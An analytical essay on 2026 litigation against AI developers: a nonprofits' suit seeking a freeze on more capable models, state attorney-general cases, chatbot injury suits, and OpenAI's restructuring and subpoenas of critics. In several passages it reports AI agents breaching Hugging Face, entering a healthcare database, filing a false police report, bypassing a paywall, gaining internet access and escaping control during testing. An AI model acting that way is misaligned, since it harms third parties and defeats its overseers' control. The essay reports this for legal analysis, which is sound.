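Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds that the injunction would also prohibit work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight.

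None of the plaintiffs is a safety research organisation. Public Citizen is a long-established consumer group, Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on AI risk. In their joint press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the head of the Irreplaceable Education Fund talked about jobs, schools and electricity bills as well as catastrophe. The supporters in 2023 had wanted an alliance much like this one.

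AI safety specialists helped with the legal work. Tyler Whitmer of LASST, the litigation nonprofit, is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, alongside Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. LASST doesn't test models, so it doesn't risk losing access to them by litigating.

The plaintiffs begin with recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and went unnoticed by the company for days. Other agents got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia. The plaintiffs then quote the developers. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic had said in a securities filing two days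 earlier that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The plaintiffs cite the developers' own warnings about the danger of AI and write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Having given those warnings to legislators and investors, the developers will find it hard to tell the judge that the danger is imaginary. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, found the evidence that AI systems had evaded safety controls credible, but still considered the claims about existential threats speculative. The judge may well agree, since an executive's guess doesn't prove what will happen.

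### Do the nonprofits have standing?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Almost anyone could sue under it until 2004, when voters limited private suits to plaintiffs who had suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice. This seems to rule out a group whose complaint is the risk of human extinction.

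The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms threatened by each company's models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had discouraged doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding, partly by advising doctors, and the court held that this time could count as lost money or property.

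Under the ruling, the organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the organisation must have spent resources responding to the practice. Money spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, doesn't count.

Heat Initiative could probably meet these conditions if it can show, for example, that its staff dropped a planned campaign so they could deal with a developer's new chatbot. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because opposing dangerous AI is its normal work and a judge might ask what it would otherwise have been doing. A safety research organisation would face the same question. METR could show that its staff spent weeks investigating an incident, but investigating AI systems is its normal work.

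The plaintiffs must also connect their losses to each defendant. The incidents on the first page of the complaint involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they may find it harder to show that Meta forced anyone to change their plans.

Suits like this are harder to bring in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot give itself standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against the defendant's conduct. That is probably one reason the nonprofits chose a state court and a state law.

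### What would they have to prove?

The UCL has no list of forbidden practices. To show that something is "unlawful", a plaintiff normally borrows a violation from another law, and to show that it is "unfair" a plaintiff may point to a policy that the legislature has adopted. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

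1. making AI systems that recursively improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the firmest basis, because California already prohibits unauthorised access to computers. But the criminal statute requires a person to act knowingly, and in these incidents nobody at the company seems to have told the agents to break in. The plaintiffs cite a California law that bars developers from using the defence that their AI acted autonomously. This helps the plaintiffs, but developers can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

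No California statute bans self-improving AI or superintelligence. The plaintiffs rely instead on the policy of promoting safe development of frontier AI, which the legislature expressed in SB 53. That law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The developers can argue that legislators considered the danger and chose transparency over prohibition, and that a judge should respect that choice. The plaintiffs could reply that requiring developers to publish a safety plan doesn't make it lawful to build something that no plan can make safe. The developers have the stronger argument, at least for models that have not yet hurt anyone.

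The plaintiffs therefore need to rely on public nuisance, an old and flexible legal doctrine. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that poisons the air. Private plaintiffs can normally sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury, but the nonprofits may be able to avoid this requirement by basing a UCL claim on the nuisance.

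The harms that plaintiffs can prove are relatively small, and the enormous ones have not happened. A hacked company and a false police report are serious, but they are separate events with different victims. An AI catastrophe would affect everybody, easily meeting the requirement that a nuisance affect a considerable number of people, but plaintiffs would have to show that it is coming. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance in advance, and the UCL expressly covers someone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, but judges generally want more than a reasonable fear.

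Causation will also be difficult to prove. If a model from one of five companies might someday cause a disaster, it is hard to say which company is creating the nuisance now. California's litigation over lead paint offers plaintiffs some hope. Local governments there persuaded the courts that several manufacturers had helped create a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous. The governments did not have to show which manufacturer's paint was in which home. But the paint was already on the walls, and the case, which began in 2000, ended only in 2019, with a $305 million settlement. Developers expect to build far more powerful models long before a case of that length would finish.

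### Would a judge order a halt?

A preliminary injunction could take effect much sooner. A California judge deciding whether to grant one considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. If the judge takes Amodei's 25% literally, the second question is easy, because no loss of revenue compares with a one in four chance of disaster. A judge who doesn't take such numbers seriously will weigh a certain and immediate cost to five huge companies against a speculative harm.

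Lawyers were sceptical of the idea even before the nonprofits sued. A September Law360 article was headlined "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". California judges can decline to hear a UCL claim that would draw them into complicated economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI is a very clear example. OpenAI raised a similar defence a year before the article, when a Hawaii resident sued to halt ChatGPT there and claimed in Scientific American that it interfered with public rights. The company called the matter a political question, which judges should leave to elected officials.

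The order would also be hard to enforce. The judge would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than an old one that was better at chemistry and worse at coding. That would probably require evaluators, so an organisation that had stayed out of the lawsuit could end up with an important role in it. Because no company could exceed its own best model, the order would freeze the present ranking, and Meta, for example, could not build a model that matched one Anthropic was already selling.

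An injunction also binds only the companies in the case. This one would cover five rivals, which partly answers Scott Alexander's worry about shaming the most careful companies. But it would leave out Chinese developers and any American company the nonprofits did not sue.

A court therefore seems unlikely to order a complete freeze. A narrower order is more plausible, perhaps one requiring outside tests before a company gives its agents internet access. That would fall far short of what the plaintiffs want, but it would still achieve considerably more than most safety campaigns have.

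The suit avoids some of the objections from 2023. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the UCL, so a developer cannot simply pay for the harm and carry on, and it will not be led to focus on whichever injury costs it the most in damages. The plaintiffs are suing over the same danger that worries safety researchers, so royalties would not satisfy them. A loss in the trial court would not bind other judges. The risk to future cases would come from a published appellate decision, particularly if the court went beyond standing and held that developing frontier AI was lawful.

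There is little sign so far that the suit has damaged cooperation with research organisations. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, four days after the nonprofits sued it. It had surely negotiated most of the terms beforehand, but it did not cancel the agreements. This fits Katja Grace's suggestion that some groups can apply pressure while others keep their access, though it would have been a better test if one of the assessors had joined the suit.

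No defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November. California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the first replies were not due until about mid-December. The developers will probably begin by arguing that the case should fail even if every alleged fact is true.

### The states' cases

State attorneys general have an advantage over nonprofits because they can enforce consumer law on the public's behalf without having suffered a loss themselves. The table compares their cases with the private ones.

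| Case | Legal basis | What the plaintiffs want or wanted | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | A freeze on more capable models | Filed 12 November 2026; no response or ruling by the next day |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer protection, public nuisance, breach of duty of care | Changes to ChatGPT and outside oversight of new models | Filed 1 June 2026; September motion still pending in mid-November |
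| Eight states v. OpenAI | Each state's consumer law | Penalties and limits on self-improving AI | Filed 14 October 2026; still at an early stage in December |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability, negligence, unfair practices | Compensation and a safer product | Settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Copyright | Damages | Settled for $1.5 billion; final approval in July 2026 |

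Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the remedies he wanted, including a finding that selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance and a ban on collecting children's data without notice.

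In September, Florida's attorney general asked for much more. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that his motion would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

OpenAI paused its training eight days before Florida filed this motion on 28 September. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI's own account, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training while the motion was still pending. The Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, reports that "after Florida's filing" a spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models. Bot Mutiny summarised this as a pause that followed the filing, but the spokesperson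 was describing something that had already happened. The June lawsuit may have made the company a little more cautious in general, but there is no evidence that Florida caused the pause.

The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in their complaints. Many of the claims resemble those that states made against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which were settled in August. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the central allegation as being that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

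The states also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This is one of the strongest demands any government has made of an AI developer, but it is only loosely connected to the harm in the complaint. A judge who believes ChatGPT coached teenagers to hurt themselves may order better protection for teenagers and see no reason to interfere with the company's internal research. OpenAI also could not easily prove that it had complied, because there is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values.

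Even so, the states may achieve more than the nonprofits. They have clear authority to sue, evidence that people have already suffered, and enough power to make a company negotiate. Their settlements are also usually public, unlike many private ones. If OpenAI agreed to outside oversight of new models to end nine cases at once, it would not matter much that a judge might never have ordered that oversight.

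### The injury cases

NPR counted more than 30 lawsuits filed against AI companies by early September 2026 over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to the OPB report. Most were about ChatGPT. Several more followed over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia*, the case that Tech Justice Law helped to bring after a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, became emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. The defendants tried to have the case dismissed in 2025, arguing mainly that users have a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's output. According to *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025), the judge rejected this argument at that stage and allowed all but one of the claims to continue. She also treated the chatbot app as a product. Software companies had often escaped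 liability by describing what they sold as a service, which is harder to call defective.

The ruling could help future plaintiffs, because developers of far more dangerous systems might also claim that an injunction would violate their freedom of speech. But one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeal court will confirm or reverse it. Opponents of litigation predicted secrecy, and it has been a real drawback in this case.

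Injury cases seem to change products. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and about a month later the company introduced parental controls. Legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

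These are also the changes we would expect if damages steer safety work towards the costliest injuries. The claims in Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, all of which require that someone has already been harmed. A person whom a model might have harmed if it had escaped has no similar claim. Still, a company that learns to test its chatbot properly before release may build habits and hire staff that help with larger risks, and it is hard to see how protecting teenagers would make those risks worse.

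### Will developers disclose less?

Plaintiffs have drawn heavily on what developers publish about safety. The nonprofits quote a DeepMind research paper on catastrophic risk. They also cite staff who resigned, including David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* reports that he said the danger was worse than a nuclear meltdown. The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) points out that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls. The Raines' lawyers used successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for its models to argue that the company had weakened its protections against self-harm.

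A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company should publish less. One participant in the 2023 debate predicted that punishing companies for their public products would make AI research more closed. Safety researchers would lose a lot from this, because most have no special access and depend on system cards, incident reports and published safety frameworks.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a lawsuit by AI users from two states, who argue that four developers (Google, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic) broke competition law when they agreed in public to slow down together. Developers can therefore be sued for calling for a collective slowdown as well as for moving too fast, which might lead executives to say nothing about the pace of AI.

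However, the cases punish different kinds of statement. Florida and the eight states are suing because OpenAI allegedly told customers that its product was safe. A company that wants to avoid such a suit should describe the risks more frankly. The nonprofits' suit discourages frankness, because it uses frank descriptions of risk as evidence. A company facing both kinds of case may replace specific findings with vague warnings that anything could go wrong. Securities filings already contain warnings like these, which are of little use to a researcher who wants to know how often a model tried to disable its monitor.

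There is little evidence that lawsuits have made developers more secretive. OpenAI kept publishing its rules for models after the Raines cited them in their lawsuit. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, although Florida was already suing it. Anthropic included its warning about insurance in its share-sale filing because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. A company may also do worse in court if the other side finds internal emails about a danger it never mentioned in public. But outsiders can't see what a company's lawyers remove before publication. The nonprofits' suit was also only a few weeks old in early December, and its effect on what researchers may publish could take a year or more to appear.

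Plaintiffs could reduce the danger by choosing their evidence carefully. Researchers have less reason to keep quiet if a suit relies on a hacked database and a chief executive's public boasts than if it relies on an honest incident report. Courts already limit the use of later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Legislators could protect prompt reports of AI incidents with a similar rule.

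Compulsory disclosure is the more dependable protection, since a company cannot respond to a lawsuit by withdrawing information that the law requires it to publish. SB 53 already compels disclosure to some extent, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LASST is defending another disclosure law, on training data, in xAI's case against California. That law also requires developers to state whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted work or synthetic data, according to the press release *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public's Right to Know*, published by 01net. xAI's appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit when S.T.O.P. updated its summary in July 2026. Whitmer, who filed LASST's brief in that case, is now quoting developers' warnings against them in San Francisco. If xAI wins its appeal, developers may publish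 less that he can quote.

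## What did the legal fight over OpenAI's restructuring achieve and cost?

The suits seeking to halt AI development have not yet produced results, but an earlier legal campaign has. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control over its business. Safety groups and former employees opposed it in court briefs, letters to state officials and published research. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring, which kept some of that control. By then it had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, most of which had taken no part in the lawsuit it was fighting.

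### Why critics cared about OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. OpenAI capped investors' profits and promised the nonprofit everything above the cap. It also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Its charter committed it to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that rival.

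Investors reportedly disliked this arrangement after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board briefly fired Sam Altman. Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business. Such a corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

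Critics treated this as a safety question because a charity's board can turn down a profitable but dangerous release without wronging anyone, while directors who answer to shareholders have much less freedom to do so. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, would also have lost most of their power over OpenAI. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, said in a statement quoted by NBC DFW, "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed."

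This argument's weak point is that the nonprofit had rarely used its power. When the board used it to fire Altman, he soon returned. The critics were defending a safeguard that had never clearly worked, though strengthening it would be easier than restoring it once the company had abolished it.

### Two briefs in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations, and asked a federal court in Oakland for a preliminary injunction against the conversion.

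On 29 December 2024 Encode (2024), a youth-led advocacy group, filed an amicus brief supporting the injunction. The AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton backed it. Judges considering an injunction must weigh the public interest as well as the interests of the two sides, and Encode focused on the public interest. It argued that OpenAI's board had made binding commitments to the public to develop safe and beneficial technology, and that removing nonprofit control would undermine those commitments.

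Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief but refused the injunction in March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, she called the remedy "extraordinary and rarely granted". According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She still recognised the public interest at stake and the potential for harm, and offered an early trial on the central claims. This was close to Encode's argument, but Musk's lawyers had every reason to make the same point, so the brief may have changed little.

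A group of former OpenAI employees then asked to file their own brief. They presumably knew more than Encode about what the company had promised its staff, but the judge refused because she did not find their documents helpful for her ruling. She may have treated Encode differently because it wrote while the injunction was still undecided.

Some people in the field wondered why Open Philanthropy, an early funder of OpenAI, did not join the legal fight. A reply in the forum thread *Christ, why isn’t OpenPhil taking any action* suggested that people connected with the foundation might be witnesses at the trial, which would be a reason to keep quiet. The judge might also see a brief from the foundation as an attempt to get Musk extra pages of argument. These are ordinary legal reasons for silence that would apply even to a funder with no loyalty to any AI developer.

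Encode's brief put the group on the same side as OpenAI's competitor in a bitter feud, and OpenAI later used that to justify investigating the group.

### Letters to the attorneys general

Critics who lacked standing to sue could turn to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who didn't need it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

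In April 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to oppose the plan. The signatories argued that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefited humanity, not to build it, so the attorneys general should ask whether the new structure would serve that mission. Fortune counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees, Hinton, and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. So at least one prominent figure from a safety research organisation was willing to ask state officials to block a developer's plans.

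On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter published the same day, Altman admitted that in 2015 the founders had no detailed idea of how they would accomplish their mission, as Lawfare recounts. A week later Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again. The group thought the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but OpenAI had released few details, so the group analysed what the nonprofit would get under Delaware law if the company promised nothing more. This was useful because "control" could have meant little more than a large block of shares.

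The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, Tyler Johnston, did the campaign's most research-like work. According to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the group produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how the company had changed, and organised an open letter that drew more than 10,000 signatures. The letter asked OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring. Not For Private Gain later cited the Files on directors' conflicts of interest, so the research reached the people arguing with regulators.

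### What OpenAI agreed to

The two attorneys general agreed on 28 October 2025 not to object to a revised plan, after obtaining 20 concessions. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
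| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond its votes as a shareholder | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of the company's directors |
| Can attorneys general intervene? | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to stop and help a careful rival survive? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but it is not in the company's founding certificate |
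| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

Most of the safety conditions are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- The company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide safety and security issues.
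- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, a second director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before a change of control or of mission, and pay for any experts the state hires to review it.

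Not For Private Gain judged the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The group regretted that directors could still put profit first when lobbying. It also noted that other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it may now have a financial reason to prefer speed.

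Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The membership of the two boards supports his view. Almost all the same people sat on the nonprofit's board and the business's, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

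### The first year under the new structure

In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once advised Open Philanthropy, to the nonprofit's board. This met the requirement for a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, called the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. That seems slightly ungenerous, because the attorneys general had required a separate director and OpenAI chose one who takes the dangers of AI very seriously.

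The review also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams, but it dates the closures over roughly two years, so the agreement cannot have been in force for all of them. Its criticism of the safety committee is more worrying. The memorandum gives the committee authority but sets no minimum staff or budget, and a few part-time directors may struggle to supervise thousands of employees.

The committee's power to halt a release was also of little help in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, because OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models that nobody had yet proposed to release. The committee oversees safety during development too, but it did not prevent the breach.

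On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also said OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

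OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the regular meetings promised in 2025 did not give the state the information it wanted in time. But the memorandum left California free to sue OpenAI over other matters, despite the company's concessions.

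### How much credit do the campaigners deserve?

OpenAI changed its plan 18 days after the April letter, but the letter may not have caused the change. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, before Encode filed its brief and six months before Not For Private Gain wrote to her. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and doesn't mention the campaigners. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting a year and a half and extensive negotiations. Officials have an interest in claiming credit, but Jennings and Bonta also had the power to stop the deal, which Not For Private Gain did not.

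Musk probably contributed too, partly by accident. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, which Not For Private Gain noted in a footnote. Altman's side may therefore have already wanted the nonprofit to have the right to appoint directors, although it looks like a concession to safety advocates. Musk's lawsuit also created a risk that a court would later undo the conversion, which gave OpenAI a reason to choose a structure that was easier to defend.

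Investors mostly pushed the other way, towards a more conventional company, and OpenAI needed their money and hoped eventually to sell shares to the public. Their impatience may have strengthened the attorneys general's position, since a long delay would have been expensive. Investor pressure also helps to explain what the campaigners lost. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that nonprofit control over AGI would have been hard to reconcile with a public share sale.

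The attorneys general would very likely have demanded some concessions even if the campaigners had sent no letter. The campaigners can most plausibly claim to have improved the details. They gave two busy state offices free and unusually expert analysis, and the final terms addressed many of the concerns in their May letter. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called OpenAI's readoption of its charter "one of the key concessions", but it isn't clear who first suggested it. Jennings said that the primacy of the safety mission had been a priority from the start of her review.

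Even a modest contribution would be impressive for a campaign this small, and it required very little confrontation in court. The attorneys general got their concessions by negotiating with a company that needed them not to object, and outsiders seldom find a developer in that position.

### The verdict in Musk's case

Musk's own case went to trial, although the restructuring was already complete. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the charitable trust claim, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. Musk wanted the 2025 restructuring reversed, Altman removed and $150 billion in damages.

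Musk lost on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial. The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. He claimed to have understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner. The cut-off for one of the claims was August 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

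Jurors had to skip the verdict form's remaining questions about a claim once they found that it had been filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Safety groups therefore can't cite the case as proof that OpenAI did anything wrong, though it doesn't prove that the conversion was lawful either.

Musk promised to appeal, but there was still a procedural obstacle by late summer. The trial covered only part of his lawsuit, and a plaintiff normally has to wait for the rest to finish. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written after 10 August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. (xAI does have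 an appeal against OpenAI before the Ninth Circuit, but it concerns trade secrets.)

His remaining claims are mostly about competition. The judge appointed a mediator on 1 July to help settle them, as MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI has its own claims against Musk for unfair competition and interference with its business.

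The trial did make useful documents public. *OpenAI Report Card* uses them to show that Altman held personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general then asked the federal securities regulator to examine his dealings before any share sale. The campaigners had worried about such conflicts in 2025 but could not force OpenAI to hand over the evidence.

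### What OpenAI demanded from its critics

OpenAI had the same power to demand evidence, and used it to subpoena people outside the case. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. In an American federal lawsuit, a party's lawyer can usually issue one without first persuading the judge that it is reasonable. Recipients can object, but they generally need a lawyer to do so.

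In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reported that OpenAI had served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. Encode was campaigning for California's SB 53, and Calvin told the full story only after the bill had passed. On 19 August Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal papers for the Midas Project.

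By October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and LASST, whose lawyers had helped to write the Not For Private Gain letters. Particle News noted that six of the seven had no involvement in Musk's lawsuit. The seventh, Encode, had only filed its brief.

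In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to involve Zuckerberg in his takeover bid. OpenAI also asked for any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's answer that no such documents existed. Johnston said that OpenAI had asked him for much more, including all the former employees and congressional offices the Midas Project had spoken to, and what it had told the former employees.

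Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that this was intimidation. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. According to The Decoder, he also told critics that serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it would fit with other standards, The Decoder reported.

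It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask Encode about Musk. A company fighting a rival in court may want to know whether a supposedly independent supporter is working for that rival, and so might a judge. That reason is much less convincing for the other six groups. A narrow question about Musk's money would have addressed Kwon's concern, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered it if asked. Concern about Musk's funding also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a list of congressional offices. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking any money from him.

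*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticised the tactic. The criticism from current employees is notable because they had something to lose.

It is unclear how most of the demands ended. The May verdict depended on when Musk should have sued, so it would have been the same regardless of who funded the Midas Project. Recipients still had to deal with the subpoenas, about nine months before anyone knew that the verdict would depend on timing.

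### Why small groups and confidential sources suffer most

OpenAI already had a large legal team working on Musk's case, so each extra subpoena added very little work. Johnston had no staff to share the work with, so the Midas Project did nothing else while he searched old messages or talked to lawyers. The San Francisco Foundation could presumably handle a similar request with much less disruption.

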